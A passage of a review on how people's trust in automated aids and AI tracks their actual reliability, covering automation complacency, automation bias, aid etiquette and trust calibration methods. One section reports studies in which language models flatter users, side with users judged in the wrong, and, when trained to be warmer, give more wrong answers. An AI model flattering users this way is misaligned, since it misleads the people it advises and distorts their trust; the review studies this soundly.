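For B, this gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.90, which is correct. For A, it gives 1.5, which is impossible. An operator who knew that she was right only 70% of the time could work out that A shares her errors, because a system with unrelated errors could agree with her in at most 70% of cases.

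Suppose she believes she is right 95% of the time. The same formula then gives an accuracy of 94% for A and 68% for B, and both figures seem plausible. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has overrated herself and assumed that A's errors are unrelated to hers. Lu and Yin connect their findings to "naive realism", the tendency to see one's own judgement as objective and people who disagree as uninformed or biased.

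### How much feedback is enough?

Lu and Yin's second experiment repeated the first with 466 new participants, but after the first 20 dates, people also saw the model's overall accuracy on those dates, which was either 50% or 80%. The model had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of them. People now followed the model more on the last ten dates if it had been more accurate, and its earlier agreement with them made no significant difference overall.

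Learning that their model was 80% accurate was enough to stop agreement from affecting how much people depended on it, but did not entirely stop it from affecting their opinions. Among these people, those whose model had agreed with them more still considered it more competent and reliable, and trusted it marginally more. They followed it slightly less than those whose model had often disagreed with them, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

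Lu and Yin suggest that people begin to doubt themselves when they discover that a model that often disagrees with them is 80% accurate. That doubt is justified. If a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and agrees with a person on only half of them, the person must have been right on between 30% and 70%. If it agrees with the person on 80%, the person could have been right on between 60% and 100%.

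An operator who has no published accuracy figures can test the systems herself if she can find out the right answers to some cases. If she runs A and B on the same 20 cases, and their errors are unrelated, B will have the better record more than nine times in ten. But if A were right 85% of the time, she would need about 200 cases for the same chance of seeing B ahead. A small test can therefore expose a bad system that happens to agree with her, but not one that is only slightly worse than the alternative.

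Without feedback, how much people follow a model also depends on how sure they are when they agree or disagree with it. In Lu and Yin's third experiment, each of four models was right on 10 of 12 dates and agreed with the majority on eight. When the agreements were on dates people felt sure about, people followed the model less if the disagreements were also on dates they felt sure about than if they were on dates they felt unsure about. When the agreements were on dates people felt unsure about, how sure they felt about the dates they disagreed on made no significant difference.

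Lu and Yin think people may treat confident disagreements as obvious mistakes, much as people in other experiments treated errors on easy targets. But this result is less secure than the first two. Despite the design, the groups differed in how often people had actually agreed with the model. Lu and Yin therefore analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it on eight dates or fewer. Selecting people by their behaviour during the experiment can undo the benefits of random assignment.

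### Patient and interrupting aids

An aid's manner can also affect trust, even if the aid has no voice, face or personality. Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tested this with sixteen people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulator. The participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel themselves, while an aid helped them diagnose engine faults by telling them which instruments to check. Its advice was correct for either six or eight faults out of ten. Guyton (2021) set out to extend this experiment in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*.

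The patient version of the aid gave a five-second warning before offering advice. It gave no advice if the person was already making the recommended check, and it didn't suggest another check until the current one was finished. The interrupting version gave no warning, recommended checks people were already making, and urged the next check before they had finished the current one.

People diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable, and also when it was patient. They did almost as well with the patient aid that was 60% reliable as with the interrupting aid that was 80% reliable, and trust ratings showed a similar pattern. The less reliable aid came close to the more reliable one but did not surpass it, and with only 16 participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equal. People did best with the patient 80% aid and trusted it most.

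An aid that interrupts at the wrong moment distracts the operator from the diagnosis, so it helps less than its reliability suggests. If people diagnose about as many faults with the patient aid that is 60% reliable as with the interrupting one that is 80% reliable, the two are about equally capable in use, and people are right to trust them about equally. An aid's manner misleads people only if it changes their trust without changing how much the aid helps.

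Parasuraman and Miller tested four more people to see whether any interruption would have had the same effect. This time the aid interrupted with general reminders, such as not to forget the engine, instead of specific instructions. Its intrusiveness made no significant difference to diagnosis or trust, and the researchers took this as a sign that rudeness mattered more than interruption. But four people are far too few to rule out an effect of interruption.

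### When rudeness helps

Guyton's experiment was much larger and varied tone instead of timing. The analysis covered 204 students, who had ten seconds to find the closest pair of objects on a map. The objects were taxis and customers for some students and friendly and enemy units on a battlefield for others, but the task was otherwise the same. An aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time listed the possible pairs either in random order or from best to worst.

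After each trial, the polite version praised a right answer, or apologised for a wrong one and encouraged the student to do better next time. The rude version only confirmed a right answer and blamed the student for a wrong one, for example by saying that the mistake had cost the company a fare.

| Task | Feedback | Answers right | Total trust score (40 to 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxis** | Polite | 64.3% | 225 |
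| **Taxis** | Rude | 68.9% | 224 |
| **Battlefield** | Polite | 65.6% | 222 |
| **Battlefield** | Rude | 65.3% | 222 |

In the taxi task, students did better with the rude version of the aid, and trust scores were almost identical throughout. Guyton found a significant overall difference on one of the four trust questions, which asked students how confident they were that they could succeed without the aid. Students with the polite version gave higher ratings on this question, but it measured self-confidence rather than trust.

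catlab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* appears to be a later account of the same study. It reports that bad manners made students depend more on the aid and lowered their self-confidence. This extra dependence improved performance with the most capable aid, which was 80% reliable and sorted its list. Students also found the work more demanding.

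These findings make sense if people compare their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves. If the computer keeps blaming someone for errors, she may start to doubt herself and follow the aid more, even though she trusts it no more than before. That helps if the aid is better than she is, but would lead to more errors if the aid is bad.

Students with the rude version may simply have noticed their mistakes more easily, because it showed errors in red with exclamation marks, while the polite version used colour only for right answers. The analysis also appears to treat each student's four blocks of trials as coming from four different students, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. In any case, Guyton's results do not contradict the earlier experiment, because the messages came between trials, when they could not interrupt anyone's work.

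### Flattering language models

A language model can adapt what it says and how it says it to please the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit forum disputes in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

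The researchers then tested how people respond to flattery. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community, whose verdict they did not know. Those who read the flattering reply felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the source of the reply as more capable and dependable, by 0.47 points in one experiment and 0.68 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 7.

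If the forum was right, people trusted the source of the worse advice more. But a forum's moral verdict is a less certain standard than the answer to a factual question. According to a 2025 preprint of the article by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers also picked disputes in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with the forum, and these may be more debatable than most. Each participant read only one reply, so none of them chose bad advice over good.

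In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People rated the approving version's capability 0.43 points higher and were more likely to want to use it again.

This experiment is more realistic but provides less evidence about accuracy, because nobody established who had been right in the conflicts. The disapproving version had to disapprove even if the user had done nothing wrong. Participants may therefore have been right to trust it less, and those who trusted the approving version more may have been lucky that its approval was warranted. The experiment also had no neutral version, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from approval raising trust and how much from disapproval lowering it.

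An adviser's agreement deserves more weight if the adviser would have objected had the user been wrong. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she was wrong in a quarrel. A frank friend takes her side 90% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong. If this friend supports her, she should raise the probability that she was right to 90%. If a model takes her side equally often when she is right, but also 51% of the time when she is wrong, its support should raise the probability only to 64%. She can't learn this from one conversation, because she would need to have seen how the model responds to people who are in the wrong.

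Lower trust in AI does not protect people from flattery either. In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

Cheng and colleagues worry that the problem will reinforce itself, because developers train models partly on users' ratings, and participants in all three experiments rated flattering replies higher. If developers optimise for those ratings, the less helpful behaviour will spread because people trust it. The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may flatter less, but people's preference for an adviser who takes their side does not depend on which model they use.

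### Warmth and accuracy

Developers can make a model friendlier without meaning to change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether training can make a model warmer without changing what it says. They used GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model responses from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then trained each model on the results.

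The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four sets of test questions, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

Training itself was probably not the cause, because three models the researchers trained on cold, direct versions of the same responses did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. A buyer comparing the warm and original versions by these scores would usually see no reason to prefer the original.

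Ibrahim and colleagues checked that people perceived the trained models as warmer, and their main experiments showed that a warm version can be less accurate. Those experiments did not measure trust, but other studies provide some evidence on whether people would trust the warm version more.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) compared three levels of warmth and three of competence. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised trust by 2.3 points for competence and 0.6 for warmth. But most of the gain from competence came between the lowest and middle levels, and going from the middle to the highest added only 0.34 points.

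The effects of warmth and competence showed no sign of depending on each other, so we can add them. Compared with a model that is high in both, a highly competent but cold model would lose 0.60 points of trust, while a very warm model of middling competence would lose 0.34. People would then trust the less competent model more, by about a quarter of a point. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so it is only a prediction to test. It suggests looking for reversals between two good models, where warmth might determine which one people trust more, since warmth is unlikely to make up for a bad model's lack of competence.

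A system's warmth may also make its errors harder to reject. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A warm or neutral chatbot gave each person three right and three wrong answers, and participants could look anything up. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with the neutral one. This shows that a friendly style can make people rely more on wrong answers, though not that they trust a less capable system more, since both chatbots were equally accurate.

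Whether people checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did. People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Participants were paid 10 pence per question whether they were right or wrong, so they had less reason to check than someone who needed the answer.

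### A friendly financial adviser

One study of language models comes closer to a reversal, because people used two versions of the same adviser. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), each participant played an investor with particular goals, such as a cautious investor who wanted steady dividends. Participants discussed several companies with a language-model adviser and rated each company as an investment. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with a financial expert's.

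One part of the study compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. People preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and reported more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. They were novices and did not see the expert's ranking, so they could not easily tell that the advice was worse.

The result has several limits. Only some of the study's 64 participants took part in this comparison. The ranking also measures advice indirectly, because it depends on what participants took from the conversation. The two advisers differed in all five of the usual personality dimensions, so the extra trust may not have come from friendliness alone. Emotional trust is also only part of trust, and people can feel at ease with an adviser whose competence they doubt.

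Participants were also pursuing someone else's goals, so a pleasant conversation may have mattered more to them than it would to people investing their own savings. But a real investor who wants suitable investments would be mistaken to trust the extroverted adviser more.

### Answers that sound right

People can also trust language models because their answers are fluent. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. In a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Some considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

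Fluency is a useful clue with people, who tend to hesitate when they don't know something. Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time, and speaks fluently in 80% of the cases where he is right and 30% of those where he is wrong. When he speaks fluently, he is right about 86% of the time. If a model is also right 70% of the time but is fluent in every answer, a fluent answer from it is still 70% likely to be right. A listener who trusts the model's fluent answers as much as the colleague's will overtrust the model by about 16 points, and might trust it more than a less fluent colleague who is right 80% of the time.

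If a model expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong, users could again judge its reliability partly from its manner. Without such signals, a fluent explanation can do harm even when the average result looks harmless. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people checked factual claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia. Both groups were about equally accurate overall, and the ChatGPT users were faster. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations made people less accurate.

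## Complacency with highly reliable systems

People accept some wrong answers because they sound right, and others because the system is nearly always right. Operators generally trust a more reliable system more and tend to check it less. They may therefore be right about which system deserves more trust, but still miss that system's failures because they aren't checking its output.

Researchers call this complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote a definition used to classify aviation incidents, which includes "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Because the assumption must be unjustified, an operator who rarely checks a system that rarely fails is complacent only if its failures are frequent or serious enough to warrant more checks.

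### Constant and changing reliability

In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, 24 people tracked a target with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. The computer corrected most of the 16 gauge faults in each ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to spot and correct each of the others. They knew the computer would miss some faults, but the experimenters told them to focus on the other two tasks.

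In the constant condition, the computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both conditions. After the fourth block, participants in the variable condition caught more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while the detection rate in the constant condition stayed low. When the computer stopped catching faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, participants in the constant condition improved but still caught fewer faults than those in the variable condition.

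Parasuraman and colleagues think unchanging automation leads people to form a fixed idea of it early on. The participants also had little chance to correct that idea, because a fault they missed disappeared after ten seconds.

In the constant condition, the detection rate did not differ significantly between the systems that were 87.5% and 56.25% reliable, so the experiment does not show that people check a better system less. However, the groups were too small to rule out a difference, and in a 1993 study by May and colleagues, people did detect more failures when reliability was lower.

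The computer and the participant together caught more faults in the variable condition. A rough calculation suggests that they could have done better than a participant and the constant 87.5% system together. The variable system missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, so a participant who caught 80% of them left 0.9 uncaught. The 87.5% system missed two per block, so a participant had to catch at least 55% of those to do as well. In a similar experiment with constant reliability, by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, participants caught only about 36% on average, which would leave 1.3 faults uncaught.

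This effect seems to occur only when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

### Rare failures and experienced operators

Most automation in use fails far less often than once in eight cases. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. One part of the research tested whether they would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was poorer when the displays were more demanding to check.

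Trust rose and monitoring declined as the system became more reliable. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) found that operators who reported more trust in automation also monitored worse overall. These results fit the idea that reliability reduces checking by raising trust. But reliability may also reduce checking directly, because operators who never find anything wrong get no reminder to look.

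Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

### Are some people complacent by nature?

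Evidence is contradictory on whether complacency is a stable trait, which would let a questionnaire identify the people most likely to miss failures. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, high scorers on the complacency questionnaire caught far more of the failures than low scorers. Lee and See compare this with research on trust between people, in which trusting people are no more gullible than others and are better at predicting who deserves trust. They suggest that people inclined to trust may also be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

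Prinzel and colleagues found the opposite in a 2001 study that Gawron summarises. Forty students did similar tasks, and those who scored high on the same questionnaire were worse at both monitoring and tracking, so they had not simply neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick.

The questionnaire may partly measure general inattention. Scores correlated at 0.60 with a measure of proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. Inattentive people would do worse at both tasks even if they did not particularly trust automation. Since two studies found opposite results, a high score is weak evidence that an operator is complacent.

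### Following wrong advice

Complacency can also affect how people use systems that give advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Decision aids helped the pilots when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed advice that contradicted what they could feel of the aircraft's movements. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

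In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey directly measured whether people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Eighty-eight engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They had to click to see the readings that would confirm or contradict each diagnosis, and were instructed to always check them. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

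Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed its final, wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses they had received, 5 or 20, made no significant difference. Among students who received 20, those who had seen an early failure trusted the aid less and opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others.

People trusted the aid with the worse record less, but they made better decisions when it failed again because the early failure had prompted them to check it.

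Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but seemed not to have taken in what they showed, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one appears to have noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

### When improvement leaves more errors uncaught

Suppose an operator supervises a system that handles 1,000 cases. An update raises its reliability from 90% to 95%, so it makes 50 errors instead of 100. If she caught a share *d* of the errors before the update, more errors will go uncaught afterward whenever the share she catches falls below 2*d* − 1.

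| Share of errors caught at 90% reliability | Errors left uncaught | At 95%, more errors remain if she catches less than |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 5 | 90% |
| **90%** | 10 | 80% |
| **80%** | 20 | 60% |
| **60%** | 40 | 20% |
| **50%** | 50 | – |

A careful operator can cancel the improvement by checking only slightly fewer cases. If she checks every case and catches 90% of the errors, she misses 10 of the old system's 100 errors. She will miss more than 10 of the new system's 50 errors if she checks less than about 89% of cases. An operator who caught half of the old system's errors or fewer will miss no more errors than before, even if she stops checking.

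But leaving more errors uncaught may be sensible. Suppose each check costs $1 and each uncaught error costs $20. With the 90% system, a check saves an average of $1.80 (0.10 × 0.90 × $20), so she should check every case. With the 95% system, it saves only 90 cents, so she should check none. The number of uncaught errors rises from 10 to 50, but the total cost falls from $1,200 to $1,000. If an uncaught error cost $100, a check would still save $4.50, so stopping would be complacent.

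### Recruiters with a better AI

The person who checks a system's output may not bear the consequences of its errors. Dell'Acqua models this conflict in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can follow an AI's recommendation or make an effort that guarantees the right decision. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking reduces that by 0.10. If the AI is 88% likely to be right, checking is worth 0.90 to her and following is worth 0.88, so she checks and is always right. If the figure rises to 92%, she follows the AI and her accuracy falls from 100% to 92%, which leaves her better off but gives her employer worse decisions.

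Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge whether job applicants' mathematical ability was above a certain threshold. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications. Dell'Acqua knew the correct answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table shows estimates for the other 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

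| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recruiter's decisions right** | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| **Decisions that followed the AI** | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| **Seconds per application** | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a highly significant difference. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. The one-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% AI scored 7.37 and those with the 85% AI scored 7.16 (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

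If both AIs were exactly as accurate as advertised, the figures in the table imply that recruiters corrected about half of the 85% AI's errors and about 95% of the 75% AI's. The second figure is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, but a higher correction rate for the less accurate AI fits Dell'Acqua's argument. Recruiters also overrode about 22% of the 85% AI's correct recommendations and 31% of the 75% AI's, which cancelled most of the benefit of their extra vigilance.

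Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done better without the recruiters, who reduced its accuracy to about 74%. The recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its answers. Judged by accuracy, both groups followed the AI too little. An employer who had to choose between these arrangements would do better to let the 85% AI decide alone than to give recruiters a less accurate AI to keep them attentive.

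Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the groups would replicate. The descriptions recruiters read differed in tone as well as the stated percentage. For example, the 85% AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording, rather than the ten-point difference, may have changed how hard people worked.

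Recruiters followed the worse AI less often and spent more time on their own assessment. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they trusted it more. Dell'Acqua asked them afterwards whether they had trusted the AI's recommendations, but does not report the answers.

### What an ideal monitor would miss

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to inferring complacency from missed failures. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything at once. Even one who divided her attention in the best possible way would only occasionally check a system that rarely failed, and so would miss some of its failures.

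The gauge experiment shows how strong this objection can be. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant had to look at least once every ten seconds, or 60 times per block, to be sure of seeing them all. With the 87.5% system, those 60 looks would reveal two faults, so looking that often would be worthwhile only if catching one fault mattered more than the attention that 30 looks took from the other tasks. A participant who looked every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults, but she might be making the best use of her time.

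Some of the results count against this defence. Participants in the constant condition missed more faults than those in the variable condition but did no better at tracking or fuel management. They also didn't catch a larger share of the faults when the computer missed seven per block instead of two, although each look was then three and a half times as likely to find one. An ideal monitor who knew how often the computer failed would have looked more often. But participants never learned about the faults they missed, and may have underestimated how many there were.

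Incident reports have the same ambiguity. Gawron cites Jones and Endsley's study of 143 aviation incidents, in which failure to monitor was a major problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task, ahead of overreliance on automation. A crew that misses a warning while dealing with something more urgent may have set its priorities correctly.

To tell complacency from sensible neglect, researchers must record how often operators look, for example by tracking their eyes or making them click to see a reading. They must also know how often the system fails, how long each failure stays visible, how much harm a miss does and how much each look takes away from other work. They can then calculate how often operators should look and compare that with how often they do. An operator who looks every 30 seconds is complacent if the best interval is 12 seconds but not if it is 30, whether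 or not she misses a failure.

The study should also ask operators how often they expect the system to fail. Operators who check too seldom because they underestimate the failure rate need better information, while those who know the true rate and still check too seldom need a different incentive or a task that leaves them more time. Researchers must also ask operators what the readings showed, because the four students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study who looked at the readings without taking them in would pass a test based on clicks alone.

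## Bringing trust closer to capability

Researchers have tried to give operators a better idea of what a system can do by stating its error rate, showing its confidence in each answer, explaining its reasoning, letting people practise with its failures and warning them about its limits. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust. None of the studies took place in the field, only two papers concerned medicine, and few researchers recruited experts, even for expert tasks such as screening baggage.

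### More trust or a better match?

A remedy can raise trust without bringing it closer to capability. Suppose people use two systems, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%. The table shows made-up trust ratings, out of 100, for two remedies. In one, the systems apologise after every error. In the other, people see each system's record.

| | Trust in 60% system | Trust in 90% system | Average | Difference |
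|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 65 | 75 | 70 | 10 |
| **Apologies** | 80 | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| **Record** | 55 | 85 | 70 | 30 |

The apologies add 15 points to trust in both systems, but people distinguish the systems no better than before. The record triples the difference in trust between the systems and leaves average trust unchanged. Measuring only average trust would therefore make the apologies look better.

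Real apologies may work in a similar way. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot's attempts to repair trust improved people's views of its benevolence and integrity, but generally not of its ability. That seems right, since apologising for an error doesn't make a machine less likely to repeat it.

Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of measuring calibration. The most common was to check whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Every row of the table passes this test, so the test can't show which remedy is better or whether people trust either system too much.

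Other researchers correlated trust with reliability. The correlation shows how closely trust follows capability, but it can be high even for someone whose trust changes too much whenever reliability changes.

The third method compares behaviour with the best policy, and 18 of the papers used a behavioural measure of this kind. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants could check each image for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate it to an aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers worked out how many images people should delegate in each condition, so delegating 18 might count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This is close to the decision-theoretic standard, but people may delegate too much because they want less work, not because they trust the aid too much.

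### Stating how often the system is wrong

Telling people a system's error rate helps when they cannot count the errors themselves. Lu and Yin found that this can stop people from judging the system by how often it agrees with them. People could also learn from the rate that an update has made a poor system good.

However, the figure has to measure what the operator wants to know. In their mine-detection experiment, Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants to expect false alarms on 24% of trials at one setting and 12% at the other. These percentages were actually the shares of mine-free images that would trigger a false alarm. Half of the images contained a mine, so false alarms occurred on only half as many trials as these participants were told to expect.

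| | Higher setting | Lower setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Mine-free images with a false alarm** | 24% | 12% |
| **All images with a false alarm** | 12% | 6% |
| **Alarms that are false** | 21% | 13% |

An operator who sees a box on the screen needs the figure in the last row, which participants did not get.

Participants who were told the system's false alarm rates trusted it more than those who were not, even though the rates, taken literally, made it sound worse than it was. The increase in trust did not differ significantly between the two settings. The information also did not make people significantly better at telling mines from other objects. With the system, participants were right on 81% of images at the lower setting and 82% at the higher one, compared with 84% in a later session without it. The informed group therefore placed more trust in a system that did not clearly improve people's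 accuracy. The information did help in one respect, because the informed group's readiness to report a mine stayed about the same at both settings, while the uninformed group's did not.

Telling people about a system can improve their behaviour even when their trust ratings do not seem better calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study by Khastgir and colleagues in which people learned what an automated vehicle could and could not do. This raised trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, much as the apologies in the table do, but it also reduced accidents with the less capable one. Perhaps the drivers trusted that vehicle more because they knew when to take over.

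A false reliability figure may do little harm if people can see the results. In another study in the survey, by Rechkemmer and colleagues, users quickly disregarded wrong information about reliability and adapted to what they observed. People who never see the results need the figure most, but they can't correct it this way when it is wrong.

### Showing confidence case by case

An overall error rate does not show which answers are wrong. Suppose an aid is right in 78 of 100 cases and its user is right in 75. If she knows only these totals, she does best to follow the aid every time. Now suppose the aid marks 70 of its answers as confident, and 63 of those are right, compared with 15 of the other 30. If she follows the confident answers and decides the rest herself, she gets about 86 cases right, assuming she is equally accurate on both groups of cases. If the marks were random, the same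 policy would get only about 77 right, slightly fewer than the 78 she would get by always following the aid.

Her trust in the aid as a whole need not change, because the aid is still right 78% of the time. A questionnaire could therefore miss the improvement. Holland and colleagues showed that this can happen in an experiment with coloured squares, where dependence followed the aid's reliability while trust ratings stayed flat. Having to answer before seeing the aid's recommendation might discourage people from following the aid blindly, but every participant had to answer first, so the experiment can't show whether this helped.

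Confidence displays have done fairly well in trials. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues describe earlier work that compared image classifiers whose stated confidence matched their accuracy with classifiers that reported high confidence about everything. People worked faster and more accurately with the well-matched classifiers and thought they performed better. In related experiments, people gave the lowest ratings to models that performed badly but reported high confidence. The survey also includes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing confidence levels improved calibration, and one by McGuirl and Sarter in which regular updates on reliability worked better than a fixed figure.

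An uncertainty display can also raise trust in wrong answers. Wischnewski and colleagues report that unreliable uncertainty cues led to overtrust in one study. A user who has learned to check only the uncertain answers will miss any wrong answer that the system marks as certain.

Harris and colleagues' experiment shows that people can feel they understand a system better and still do worse with it. They asked 130 people to correct a model that sorted pictures of animals into cats and dogs. Each round had 15 pictures and lasted 18 seconds. A yellow border marked any answer with less than 80% confidence, including all five errors in each round. Some participants saw errors on cats and dogs, while the others saw errors on animals such as squirrels, which the model could not classify. The second group thought the model's workings were clearer but corrected fewer errors. The two groups saw different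 pictures, which may explain the difference in corrections. Both groups had the yellow borders, so the experiment does not show how much the borders helped.

Another approach is to warn users only when they seem to need it. Okamura and Yamada showed people a cue when they ignored the system while it was accurate or relied on it while it was inaccurate. People who got these cues did better than people who saw the system's performance all the time. The method requires the system to estimate its own accuracy, which it is least likely to manage in unfamiliar conditions.

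### Explaining the reasoning

Explanations are meant for users who cannot predict a system's errors. The railway signallers who said they understood their route-setting system also intervened less, and an explanation might give a newcomer some of that understanding.

Explanations have had mixed effects on calibration in trials. In the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, visual explanations improved calibration in one experiment, while explanations of individual predictions had no effect in another. In a third, showing which features had mattered most helped, but there was no clear result for showing similar past cases or what would have changed the prediction. In a fourth, explanations were useful only when the system was unreliable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were worse at spotting and correcting a model's mistakes when they could see more of how it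 worked, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. People who checked factual claims with ChatGPT became less accurate when it gave a wrong verdict and explained it. In the second snowfall experiment, the weather data raised trust mainly in the less reliable service, so students distinguished less between it and the better one.

An explanation can improve calibration only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. A model for detecting skin cancer, for example, might highlight the parts of a photograph that most influenced its prediction. If it highlights a ruler beside the mole, the user has good reason to doubt the result. But she learns very little if it highlights the mole, because a wrong prediction could easily have produced the same picture.

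### Practising with failures

Drivers in the cruise-control study tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road. Training can let people experience a failure before it matters, which should mainly reduce complacency. An early failure reduced complacency among the students in the spacecraft experiment.

Trainers usually have to stage the failures. If a system fails once in 500 cases, a trainee has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 500 cases. But if the trainer puts five failures into 100 cases, the trainee may expect failures 25 times as often as they really happen and reject a good system. Telling trainees the true rate should reduce this risk. Explaining why the failures occur should also reduce it, since the students in Dzindolet's studies distrusted a reliable aid after errors unless they knew why it might err. Trainers might also start people on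 a system that already works fairly well, as Rittenberg and colleagues suggest, and introduce failures later.

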